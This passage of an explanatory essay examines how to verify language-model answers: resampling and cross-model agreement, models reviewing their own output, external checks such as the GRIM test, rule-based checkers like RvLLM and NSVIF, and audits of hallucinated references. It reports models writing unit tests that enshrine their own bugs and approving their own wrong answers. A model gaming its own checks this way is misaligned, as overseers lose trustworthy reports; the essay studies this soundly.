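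GPT-4.1 is an older model, and these figures do not apply to the models of late 2026. The main study did not cover models trained to reason at length before answering. Participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version. Some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer in the key, which makes consistent errors look more common than they are. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a recorded version and again found that GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than the mini model's but no more accurate. In a small test of newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 had high agreement on 88 percent of 48 GPQA questions and was wrong on 36 percent of those. The less expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20 percent of its high-agreement questions, so the usefulness of agreement varies a lot even between these two models from the same company.

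Some of the agreement had little to do with science and depended partly on the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content for only 56 percent of them. Repeating a question word for word would not reveal this, which is a reason to change the wording and order when asking again.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalyzed Ding's data to find out where wrong agreement comes from. They assumed that GPT-4.1 has fixed preferences among the answers to each question and draws every sample independently from them. To avoid circularity, they estimated the preferences for each set of 50 samples from other sets on the same question. Fixed preferences alone reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA and 59 to 78 percent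 on AIME. For five other models that the researchers tested themselves, fixed preferences reproduced nearly all of it. So most wrong agreement, at least on GPQA, is what you would expect from repeatedly sampling a model that leans towards a wrong answer. The researchers conclude that agreement is "graded evidence, not certification". Their analysis does not show why models lean towards particular wrong answers.

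### Guesses and misconceptions

Asking a model the same question again works best for catching guesses, such as the dates it gives for Kalai's birthday, because they change from one attempt to the next. Misconceptions are the hardest to catch this way because the model may have learned them from thousands of pages that repeat them, and so give the same wrong answer each time.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the prompts for 16 models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, most errors stayed the same from prompt to prompt. On the medical questions of Med-HALT, many answers changed. Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35 percent on Med-HALT with every version of the prompt, yet it changed its answer to about 60 percent of the questions. They also tested four common methods of detecting hallucinations, which were generally better at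 separating stable answers from unstable ones than right answers from wrong ones. All the models are fairly small and old, and the questions were multiple choice.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined nine models from the Qwen and Llama families with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's default answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, asking the same question again may therefore reveal a smaller share of their remaining errors. The paper did not test the newest models, and the trend may not continue in them.

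Tan and colleagues also measured how well a method based on agreement detects errors, using the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The method scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Poor scores on self-consistent errors are almost inevitable, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. The result still matters in practice because these errors will get past any user who relies on agreement, however many samples they take.

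### Agreement between different models

A second company's model can repeat the first model's mistake, so agreement between them doesn't prove that an answer is correct, though it seems to be better evidence than agreement between two samples from one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

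Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more, and pairs of accurate models had the most similar errors. Kim and colleagues found one pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two. Similar errors also distort the results when one model grades another's answers without a reference answer.

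Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are nearly right, and good models may converge on them for good reasons. Two careful students who both miss a question will often pick the same wrong option without copying.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova compared GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items that both had answered. If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 45 items. Both were wrong on 282, and consistently wrong on 159 of those. The paper divides 159 by 45 to conclude that shared errors are 3.5 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. This apparently compares consistent errors with an expected number of errors of any kind. Dividing all 282 shared errors by 45 gives about 6.3. Neither ratio shows how often the models gave the same wrong answer, and some of the overlap must arise because some questions are hard for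 both models. But if the models do give the same wrong answers, the cause makes little difference to a user who relies on their agreement.

A majority vote among models can be wrong because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice legal questions to 15 models without web access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote could not be used to tell which one.

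Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. The 15 models were right only about 75 percent of the time on average, so a lawyer who did not know which was best would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random, though one who did know should have used the best model alone. A few of the hardest questions were also faulty or impossible to answer as asked. One had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and others referred to a document that the models were not given.

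Tan and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is compatible with the 60 percent that Kim and colleagues found, because the latter figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and those questions were multiple-choice, with few possible wrong answers. Asking a second model can therefore expose many errors that asking the first one again would miss. But when the second model agrees, the user still cannot tell whether both are right or both have made the same mistake.

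### Models that review their own answers

Instead of asking again, a user can show the model its answer and ask whether it is correct. Many automated systems do the same, such as programs that write code and then review it. One reason to expect this to work is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Checking may well reveal a mistake in adding up a column of figures, but it doesn't supply a fact the model lacks.

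Tan and colleagues tested a method that asks a model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to the word "True" as a confidence score. The AUC was between 0.67 and 0.85 for inconsistent errors and between 0.53 and 0.75 for self-consistent ones. This is better than counting matching samples, but still weak for self-consistent errors, which most need catching. Ding tried the same method with GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Its correlation with correctness was 0.19, compared with 0.31 for agreement between samples, but with so few questions the difference could be due to chance.

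A model may also approve its own answer too readily. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, gave ten models two-step tests in which a model produces something meant to have a required property and then judges whether it does. For instance, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers the new question. Models often contradicted themselves between the two steps. Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line on a soccer field as an example of something with certain attributes, and then denied that the line had all of them.

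Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared this generator-evaluator agreement with clinical mistakes. They measured how often each of the ten models reproduced errors from medical cases in which physicians had confirmed that a model's answer was wrong. More self-consistent models reproduced more of these errors, even after adjusting for the models' scores on a medical exam. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a 0.1 higher consistency score was associated with about 12 percent higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

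The result comes from comparing only ten models with each other. Within a single model, higher consistency on a medical concept did not predict more mistakes about that concept, and the study does not show that consistency causes mistakes. Much of the association depends on one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then has to judge that reasoning. A model that tends to say yes would look consistent on this test and would also miss omissions in medical advice, such as a missing warning about when to go to hospital. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate this tendency from consistency itself. They also describe the wider evidence on whether models can correct their own errors as mixed. Still, the study does not support choosing a medical chatbot for its consistency, and it gives some reason to worry about one that is always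 consistent.

### How to use agreement

Agreement is still some evidence of correctness. In Ding's study, the two were positively correlated in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, with coefficients between 0.20 and 0.59. In the financial study, the odds of an error were about eight times as high for inconsistent answers as for consistent ones.

Disagreement among samples is therefore a useful warning. Generating a few extra samples takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the subject, while finding and reading a statute may take an hour. A system can also stop sampling once a consensus has formed. In a simulation with Ding's data, doing so reduced the number of samples by 60 percent without increasing errors.

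The method works better if the user starts a new conversation each time, so that the model cannot simply repeat its earlier answer. Rewording the question, changing the order of any options and including a model from another company should expose more errors than regenerating the answer. Disagreement does not prove that the original answer was wrong, since two thirds of the inconsistent answers in the financial study were right.

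Suppose the tenant asks five times and gets a 30-day limit every time, but a penalty that is sometimes equal to the deposit and sometimes twice as much. The penalty is then the first thing to look up. If all five answers give twice the deposit, the tenant has less reason for suspicion but still has not checked the figure against the statute. The model might have learned it from a neighboring state's law, and would then probably give the same answer again.

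## What makes a check external, and what passing it proves

Looking up the penalty in the statute is an external check, unlike asking the chatbot again. Many checks fall between the two. For example, a second chatbot might look up the statute, or a friend who practises law might read the first chatbot's answer and find nothing wrong.

### Three conditions

A check is external if it meets three conditions:

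1. Something other than the model and its text fixes the standard.
2. The comparison could come out against the claim.
3. The checker does not share the model's sources of error.

Reading section 42(3) on the legislature's website meets all three conditions. The legislature set the time limit, the section might give 21 days, and if the tenant misreads it, the mistake has nothing to do with the model's training.

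Each condition can fail on its own. The standard is not independent if the tenant compares the chatbot's answer with the chatbot's own quotation of the section. A search for the phrase "penalty of twice the deposit" is unlikely to count against the claim, because it mostly returns pages that contain the phrase. A friend who read the same mistaken web page the model learned from will confirm the mistake in good faith.

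One way to test whether a check depends on the evidence is to change the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage* with six small models that answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers. When the researchers swapped each image for a similar one from the same collection, the models still accepted 66.4 percent of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4 percent of the right ones. Some verdicts should stay the same, since two similar images may show the same thing. But the models kept accepting right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so the correct image did little to help them tell the two apart.

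### Four hard cases

Suppose the tenant gives the answer to a second model that can search the web. If the model opens the official text and bases its verdict on that, the check is close to external. If it finds a blog post with the same mistake, the search has only added a citation. The check's value comes from the page, so even the model that wrote the answer can do a useful one. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists looking up a source and redoing a calculation among the ways a model can catch its own errors, because it is then looking for evidence on one particular claim. The tenant should still open the page, since the model may have misread it.

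A language model may have written the page itself. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined the sources that four AI search engines cited in answers about politics, health and the environment, and classed about 16 percent of them as AI-generated. Some were on government websites, and most of those came from two sites, one of which is PubMed Central, the US archive of biomedical papers. AI-generated text can be accurate, but a database stops being an independent standard for a claim if the entry came from a model, as when somebody copies *Harlow v. Dene Properties* from a chatbot into a list of housing cases. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) describes a likely route, in which people with no expertise use a model to combine search results into new pages that rank well in later searches. So the tenant needs to know where an entry came from. A copy of the page from before ChatGPT's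 release in November 2022 is very unlikely to repeat something a chatbot made up.

It is less clear whether a check is external when a model writes both a program and its unit tests. A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The computer does run the program, and the test can fail, but the model chose the expected output. If the model wrongly counts 31 March as the first of the 30 days, its program will give the landlord a deadline of 29 April, and the expected output in its test may well be 29 April too.

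In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much this matters. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for tasks that come with a correct reference program. The researchers kept one faulty program per task and left out those with the most obvious faults. The model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation after the faulty program or in a new conversation from the task description alone. A test counted as detecting the fault only if the faulty program failed it and the reference program passed it.

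Tests written after the program detected about 14 percent of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected about 25 percent. Asking the model to reason step by step or to question its own tests did not close the gap. With Claude Haiku 4.5, self-questioning produced almost twice as many tests, but they still detected fewer faults than the tests written from the description.

A model given faulty code may treat the fault as intended behavior and write a test that requires it. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) gives an example with a function that compares two pieces of text. But it also reports that most of the tests that passed on buggy code passed on the corrected code too, so those tests did not check the behavior the bug affects.

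A fresh conversation makes the tests more independent, but it doesn't make them good. Even 25 percent is low. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests detected at most about 30 percent of faults when the model was given inputs that trigger the fault and an explicit description of the correct behavior.

An expert who has read the model's answer is a much better checker than any of these, but perhaps not as good as one who hasn't. Experts judge the answer by a standard that comes from their training and past cases, and they are free to reject it. But the radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues sometimes followed GPT-4 when it was wrong. Some of them might have made the same mistake alone, but it is safer for experts to write down their own answer before seeing the model's.

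Hiding the earlier answer from a model is not enough. When Jin and colleagues had a model solve a question again without seeing its wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79 percent of the time. Human experts have learned from different material, so hiding the answer from them should help more, though a blurred image can mislead both a person and a model.

A narrower question worked somewhat better. The researchers took two rival answers, had the model find the smallest visible difference between them, and had a fresh copy of the model check the image for only that difference, without showing it either answer. This caught 23.9 percent of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1 percent of the right ones. An expert can do something similar by asking what the image would show if the model were wrong.

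### Ruling a claim out and settling it

Some external checks can show that a claim is false but not that it is true. The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) is a simple example that needs only a calculator. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, introduce it with an invented experiment in which 28 students rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they believe that pigs can fly. The reported mean is 5.19.

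Every answer is a whole number, so the 28 answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.179, which rounds to 5.18. The next possible total, 146, gives 5.214, which rounds to 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so the reported mean is impossible.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 articles from three leading psychology journals and found 71 they could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one mean that appeared impossible. They requested the data behind the 21 more serious cases, received it for nine, and found a reporting error in each. The causes were mostly mundane, such as selecting the wrong cells in a spreadsheet.

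A failed GRIM test shows that something is wrong, but not what. If one student left before answering, 27 answers with a total of 140 would give a mean of 5.19, and the error would be in the number of students. If each student answered three questions and the researchers averaged all 84 answers, 5.19 would also be possible, since 436 divided by 84 is 5.190. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary that was not peer reviewed, describes a real dispute of this kind. A critic said that some means in a set of studies about smell were impossible, and the researchers who ran the studies replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those means possible.

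Passing the GRIM test shows much less than failing it. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so an invented mean with a random ending passes 28 percent of the time. With 75 answers it passes 75 percent of the time, and with 100 or more the test is useless for means with two decimals. Someone who makes up 28 answers and averages them correctly will always pass. GRIM can also miss a typing error, such as 4.86 for 4.68, because both are possible means of 28 answers.

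A check of units has the same limitation. Suppose a model calculates how much of an invented drug to inject. The patient needs 350 milligrams, and the solution contains 50 milligrams per milliliter. If the model multiplies the two figures, the result is in milligrams squared per milliliter, which is not a volume, so the method must be wrong. Dividing the dose by the concentration gives 7 milliliters, which has the right units. But the units would still be right if the patient needed only 35 milligrams, and 7 milliliters would then be ten times too much. Comparing the dose with a published range might catch that error, but any wrong dose inside the range would pass.

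A decisive test shows whether a claim is true or false. For the students' mean, that would be recalculating it from the 28 original answers. Such tests are often slower or harder to carry out. When Brown and Heathers asked authors for their data, more than half did not provide it. A decisive test also settles only the claim it tests. Recalculating the mean would show whether it is correct, but not whether the students understood the question or ever existed.

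### How much a pass should raise confidence

A claim that passes a check is usually more likely to be true than it was before, even if the check could not settle it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the increase:

P(true | pass) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

- P(true | pass) is the probability that a claim is true, given that it has passed the check.
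- p is the probability that it is true before the check.
- s is the share of true claims that pass.
- f is the false-pass rate, the share of false claims that pass.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims of which 900 are true, so p is 0.9, and a check passes 99 percent of true claims. Then 891 true claims pass. If the false-pass rate is 0.05, 5 of the 100 false claims also pass, and the probability that a passing claim is true is 891/896, or 99.4 percent. If the false-pass rate is 0.6, 60 false claims pass, and the probability is 891/951, or 93.7 percent. The weaker check reduces the chance that a claim is false by only about a third, from 10 percent to 6.3 percent.

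| Probability before the check | After passing, f = 0.05 | After passing, f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

A weak check on a very reliable model can therefore justify as much confidence as a strong check on a less reliable one. But models are less reliable on obscure subjects, and users seldom know by how much.

Anyone offering a check should be able to give its false-pass rate. Overall accuracy can mislead, because a check that passes everything judges about 90 percent of claims correctly when 90 percent are true. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that if one factual statement in ten is wrong, a model judging them has to get more than 90 percent right to be useful. The models that Jin and colleagues tested had an average false-pass rate of 71 percent. Measuring the rate requires claims already known to be false, and the result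 holds only for the kinds of error in those claims. GRIM's false-pass rate is 28 percent for randomly invented means of 28 answers, but 100 percent for means calculated correctly from invented data.

Several weak checks can substitute for a strong one if they miss different errors. If two checks each have a false-pass rate of 0.6 and are independent, only 36 percent of false claims pass both, and the probability in the example that a passing claim is true rises from 93.7 to 96.1 percent. Six such checks raise it to 99.5 percent, about as good as a single check with a false-pass rate of 0.05. But if all six pass the same 60 out of every 100 false claims, the probability stays at 93.7 percent. The five checks after the first then take time and make the user feel thorough, but add no evidence.

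Checks miss the same errors when they rely on the same page, are based on the same misunderstanding, or when none of them covers the part that is wrong, as when the tenant checks everything except the penalty.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how the relation between author and checker affects the benefit of checking. The study used 37 models and nine sets of questions, and measured how much more often the answers a checker passed were right than answers overall. In the example above, this gain is 9.4 percentage points with the strong check and 3.7 with the weak one. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family, and it shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Models that were better at answering the questions were also more likely to pass their own wrong answers.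 The models are now old, but the pattern fits the shared errors between models described earlier. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical questions.

### Domain rules in a formal language

An organization that asks a model the same kind of question thousands of times can write down the rules once and have a program apply them. *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called RvLLM. An expert writes its rules in ESL (Expert Specification Language), which mixes logic with ordinary language.

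A Singapore railway regulation forbids chewing gum on railway premises. To write it in ESL, the expert defines two predicates, which are statements with a blank to fill in. InRailway(x) means that person x is on railway premises, and ChewGum(x) means that person x chews gum or tries to. The rule is then InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x), which means that if a person is on railway premises, that person is not chewing gum or trying to.

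RvLLM applies such rules in two main stages, interpretation and reasoning, which break down into four steps:

1. A language model, which the researchers call the perception agent, reads the situation and the output under test. It lists the people and things in them and marks each predicate as true, false or unknown. In one example, Alex chews gum on a crowded train until it flies out and lands on a stranger's shirt. Both people are on railway premises and Alex is chewing gum, while for the stranger this is unknown.
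2. The program puts the names into the rules and splits complicated rules into simple if-then statements.
3. Whenever everything in the "if" part of a statement is true, the program adds the "then" part to its list of facts. Alex is on railway premises, so according to the rule Alex is not chewing gum. This contradicts what the perception agent found, and the program reports it.
4. If the program derives something new instead of a contradiction, it asks the model about it and compares the answers.

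A program can check a model's arithmetic claim by asking the model about something the claim implies. If a model claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, multiplying both numbers by 10 implies that 91.1 is greater than 99, so the program asks the model whether that is true. A model that answers no has contradicted itself. But a model that answers yes passes despite being wrong both times, because the check only tests whether its answers are consistent under the multiplication rule.

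Zhang and colleagues tested RvLLM on 304 short scenarios, 280 with a violation of the railway regulations and 24 without. A research scientist spent three days translating 31 of the 53 regulations into ESL. Each of thirteen models first judged the scenarios alone, and then RvLLM checked them with the same model as its perception agent. A violation counted as found if either the model or RvLLM reported it.

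Adding RvLLM raised the share of violations found by between 15.7 and 50.2 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-4.1 missed 42.3 percent of violations alone and 18.9 percent with RvLLM. For DeepSeek-V3, the best of the thirteen, the share missed fell from 21.7 to 6.0 percent. Some increase in violations found was to be expected, because adding a second detector can never reduce the number found, and any second look would probably have found a few more. But for Gemini 2.0 Flash the share missed fell from 63.0 to 12.8 percent, which is a large drop to attribute to a second look alone.

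Under the same scoring method, adding RvLLM can't reduce false alarms, and it increased them for six of the thirteen models. Gemini 2.0 Flash raised none on its own, but with RvLLM it raised a false alarm in four of the safe scenarios, or 17.4 percent. With so few scenarios, the true rate is very uncertain.

These percentages fail the GRIM test. The table gives several models 95.7 percent on the safe scenarios, but 23 out of 24 is 95.8 percent. The other scores below 100 percent don't fit 24 scenarios either, and all of these scores fit 23. Perhaps the researchers dropped or relabeled one scenario. The mismatch doesn't affect their conclusions, but a reader can find it in a minute without knowing anything about railway law.

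RvLLM only partly meets the conditions for an external check. The legislature made the rules, a person encoded them and a program draws the conclusions. But the perception agent supplies the facts, and in this test it was the same model whose judgment RvLLM was checking. If the model misses the gum, RvLLM may miss it too. The researchers attribute most of the false alarms to the perception agent's mistakes. An ESL rule may also differ in meaning from the regulation it encodes, a problem that arises for formal proofs too.

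### Checking instructions with a constraint solver

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes NSVIF, a system that checks whether an output follows the user's instructions and has a language model write even the rules for the check. The model lists the constraints in the instructions, such as a maximum number of words or a positive tone, and writes a formula for how they combine. It then writes programs to check the constraints that a program can check, such as word count, and judges the rest, such as tone, by reading the text. Z3, a constraint solver (software that works out whether logical conditions can all be true at once), combines the results into a verdict.

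NSVIF was tested on 820 pieces of writing, 429 of which broke at least one instruction. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, NSVIF wrongly passed 23 of the 429, or 5.4 percent. When GPT-4.1 read the instructions and the text and gave a verdict on its own, it wrongly passed 347, or 80.9 percent. If 90 percent of outputs follow their instructions, a pass from NSVIF would raise the probability that a given output does so to 99.4 percent, while a pass from GPT-4.1 alone would raise it to only 91.7 percent.

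Much of the improvement came from running programs. When NSVIF kept the solver but had GPT-4.1 judge every constraint, it wrongly passed 81 texts, or 18.9 percent. GPT-4.1 tends to estimate the number of words in a text, while a program counts them.

All 23 false passes happened because GPT-4.1 changed the text it had to copy into the checking program, so the program correctly checked the wrong text. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF did worse than the model's own direct verdicts, largely because the model misjudged which constraints a program could check.

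NSVIF checks whether an answer follows instructions, not whether it is true. If the tenant asks for an answer of under 200 words that cites a section of the Act, a 150-word answer that cites an invented section passes.

### Knowledge that does not fit into rules

The obvious objection to systems like RvLLM is that much of what experts know cannot be written as rules. Programmers tried to write such rules on a large scale in the expert systems of the late twentieth century, which handled incomplete information badly and became unmanageable as they grew. Zhang and colleagues accept that a complete set of rules for an open-ended field is not feasible. Law also uses many words like "reasonable". An expert can write a predicate ReasonableTime(x), but the perception agent, which is a language model, still has to decide whether six weeks was reasonable.

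The RvLLM paper argues that incomplete rules still catch errors, and tests this on 40 inequality problems from school mathematics examinations. It applies rules for only three kinds of mistake, such as wrong factorization, to the wrong solutions of twelve models. The best result was for Qwen 2.5 7B, where RvLLM caught 12 of 23 wrong solutions (52.2 percent). Over all twelve models it caught 45 of 144, or 31 percent. But the rules covered the mistakes in only 61 of the 144, and RvLLM caught about three quarters of those. More rules would probably catch more errors, but writing them would take an expert a few days.

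The reply is convincing about solutions that fail. If a solution breaks a correct rule, and the perception agent has read the solution correctly, the solution is wrong however many other rules are missing. A pass is much weaker evidence. Because 69 percent of wrong solutions pass, a pass would raise the probability that a solution is right only from 90 to about 93 percent, even if every right solution passed. An organization that uses partial rules should therefore show users which rules the program applied. If its rules cover deadlines but not penalties, and it reports only that the tenant's answer passed, the tenant will sue for $5,400 with more confidence.

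## Checking references: whether a source exists, and whether it supports the claim

References are the easiest part of an expert text to check. Publishers, courts and libraries already keep public catalogs of what exists, so nobody has to translate rules into a formal language first, and a program can look up thousands of references overnight. But confirming that a source exists is only the first of several checks it needs.

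### Five questions about a reference

1. Does the source exist?
2. Are its details right, such as the authors, year, volume and page?
3. If the answer quotes the source, does the source contain those words?
4. Does the source support the claim?
5. Is the source still valid? A journal may have retracted the article, a higher court may have overruled the judgment, or the legislature may have amended the statute.

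Asking the questions in this order saves work. A source that does not exist cannot support anything, so a "no" to the first question ends the check. A wrong page number usually doesn't end it, since the reader can often find the right source anyway. Answering the first three questions takes only a catalog and a search function. In its test of medical answers, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) uses a program to check whether each quotation is verbatim and a language model to judge whether it supports the claim. The fourth question requires reading the source, often with some knowledge of the field. The fifth may take only a minute, but it makes more sense after the reading, because a court can overrule a judgment on one point and leave the rest standing.

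A federal court in New York drew similar distinctions in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (2026). A lawyer had filed two briefs that cited many nonexistent cases, and the court had to decide which of the faulty citations to call fabricated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reproduces much of the decision.

| Fault in the citation | How the court classed it | Question it fails |
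|---|---|---|
| A real case that supports the point, at the wrong volume or page | Not fabricated | Details |
| A correct citation with the wrong case name | Not fabricated | Details |
| A real case on the same topic, with its holding (what the court decided) completely mischaracterized | Not fabricated, but "grossly misleading" | Support |
| A case that nobody can find by name, or that is not where the brief says and has nothing to do with the point | Fabricated | Existence |

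The court fined the lawyer $2,500. She said that she checks case names against legal databases by hand, but the court did not believe she had done so here, because a check would have exposed the fake cases immediately.

Misstating what a real case decided can do more damage than citing an invented one. The other side's lawyer can expose an invented case in minutes, but has to read the judgment to notice that a real one has been misstated. Counts of fabricated references leave out these misstatements, so they don't show how often this happens.

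### How often invented references get published

Russinovich and colleagues also use a narrow definition. They count a reference as hallucinated only if the work does not exist or its author list is substantially wrong. They ignore a wrong year or venue, small variations in names, and citations of a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) that has since come out in a journal. Even so, about one in 20 papers at USENIX Security 2025, a computer security conference, had at least two likely hallucinated references, roughly the same rate as at NeurIPS. Some award-winning papers also contained likely hallucinated references.

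Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing. Their program extracted about 740,000 references, kept those that mentioned one of these conferences or the preprint archive arXiv, and compared their titles with databases. The researchers then checked by hand the 2,950 papers in which at least one title had no close match. They called a reference hallucinated if they could not find the work, or if the most similar work differed in at least two key details, such as title and authors. They found 20 papers with at least one such reference in 2024 and 275 in 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the meetings, 3.7 percent of papers had at least one. The true numbers are probably higher, since the researchers checked only some of the references.

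In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 invented references from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025. The data came from GPTZero, which sells AI detection tools and had scanned 4,841 of the conference's papers.

| Category | References | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | Nothing in the reference matches a real work |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27 | Real and invented details together, such as real authors with a paper they never wrote |
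| Identifier hijacking | 4 | A working link or identifier that leads to a different paper |
| Placeholder hallucination | 2 | Unfilled template text, such as "Firstname Lastname" |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | A title that suits the field but belongs to no real work |

Ansari did all the classifying alone, and some of the boundaries between categories are unclear, since a totally fabricated reference usually has a suitable title too. The procedure gave each of the 100 references both a primary and a secondary category, so the result the paper stresses, that every reference had a second kind of fault, could hardly have come out differently. The secondary categories are still useful for counting identifier hijacking, which was the main fault in 4 references and the secondary fault in 29. About a third of the invented references therefore had a link or identifier that led to a real paper.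 A reader who follows a link to a scholarly article still has to check that its title and authors match the reference.

GPTZero found invented references in about 1 percent of papers, while Russinovich and colleagues found at least two in about 5 percent of papers from the same conference and year. Different standards of proof are a more likely reason for the gap than different definitions, since both counts include real papers cited with badly wrong authors. GPTZero says it discovered hundreds of hallucinated references but lists only 100 confirmed ones, and its staff checked every flagged reference by hand, according to the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. Russinovich and colleagues count references that their program classified as likely hallucinated.

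A program with a very low rate of false alarms can still produce a figure like 5 percent. Suppose every paper has 50 references, all of them real, and the program wrongly flags 0.7 percent of references at random. About 5 percent of the papers would then have at least two flagged references. False alarms could account for some of the result but probably not all of it, because Russinovich and colleagues found increases at several conferences after ChatGPT's release, which a constant rate of false alarms would not produce.

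Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoid much of this problem by estimating how common fake references are rather than identifying individual ones. They searched databases for the titles of 111 million references from four archives. Some real references have always been missing from such databases, so they measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. They estimate that the four archives received 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. By August, an estimated 0.39 percent of references on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, an archive for social science, law and the humanities, were hallucinated. Peer review removed few of them. When the researchers traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, 85.3 percent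 of the hallucinated references remained.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares Zhao and colleagues' study with an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

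The *Lancet* audit verified only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number. It counted a reference as fabricated if the identifier belonged to a different work and the title was in none of the major databases, so it would miss an invented reference with no identifier. The method of Zhao and colleagues may overcount. If authors now cite more real works that databases do not cover, it would count these as hallucinated. The true level is uncertain, but both studies found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

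None of these studies shows that a language model invented any particular reference. Authors were citing nonexistent works long before ChatGPT. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) describes a reference that the publisher Elsevier made up to illustrate its preferred format. Authors had cited it more than 500 times. Authors also copy references from one another. Ansari found that one of the NeurIPS fakes had already appeared in an early version of another paper, so a model or a person could have copied it from there.

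### How RefChecker works

Russinovich and colleagues used a program called RefChecker, which anyone can download. Its documentation, Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, describes how it handles a paper:

1. A language model or a conventional text-extraction program reads the bibliography and splits each reference into title, authors, year, venue and identifiers.
2. RefChecker looks for the work in five databases: Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP and the ACL Anthology.
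3. Fixed rules select the suspicious references. RefChecker flags a reference if no database has it, if its DOI or arXiv number belongs to another paper, or if its link is broken or leads to something else. For references with three or more authors, it also flags those where fewer than 60 percent of the cited authors match. It does not flag a year that is off by one or a variation in the name of the venue.
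4. A language model searches the web for each flagged reference. It has to find a page devoted to the work itself, because an appearance in another paper's bibliography does not count.
5. If the model thinks the work is real, RefChecker compares the reference with the title, authors and year that the model found. The final verdict is that the reference is likely, unlikely or not certain to be a hallucination.

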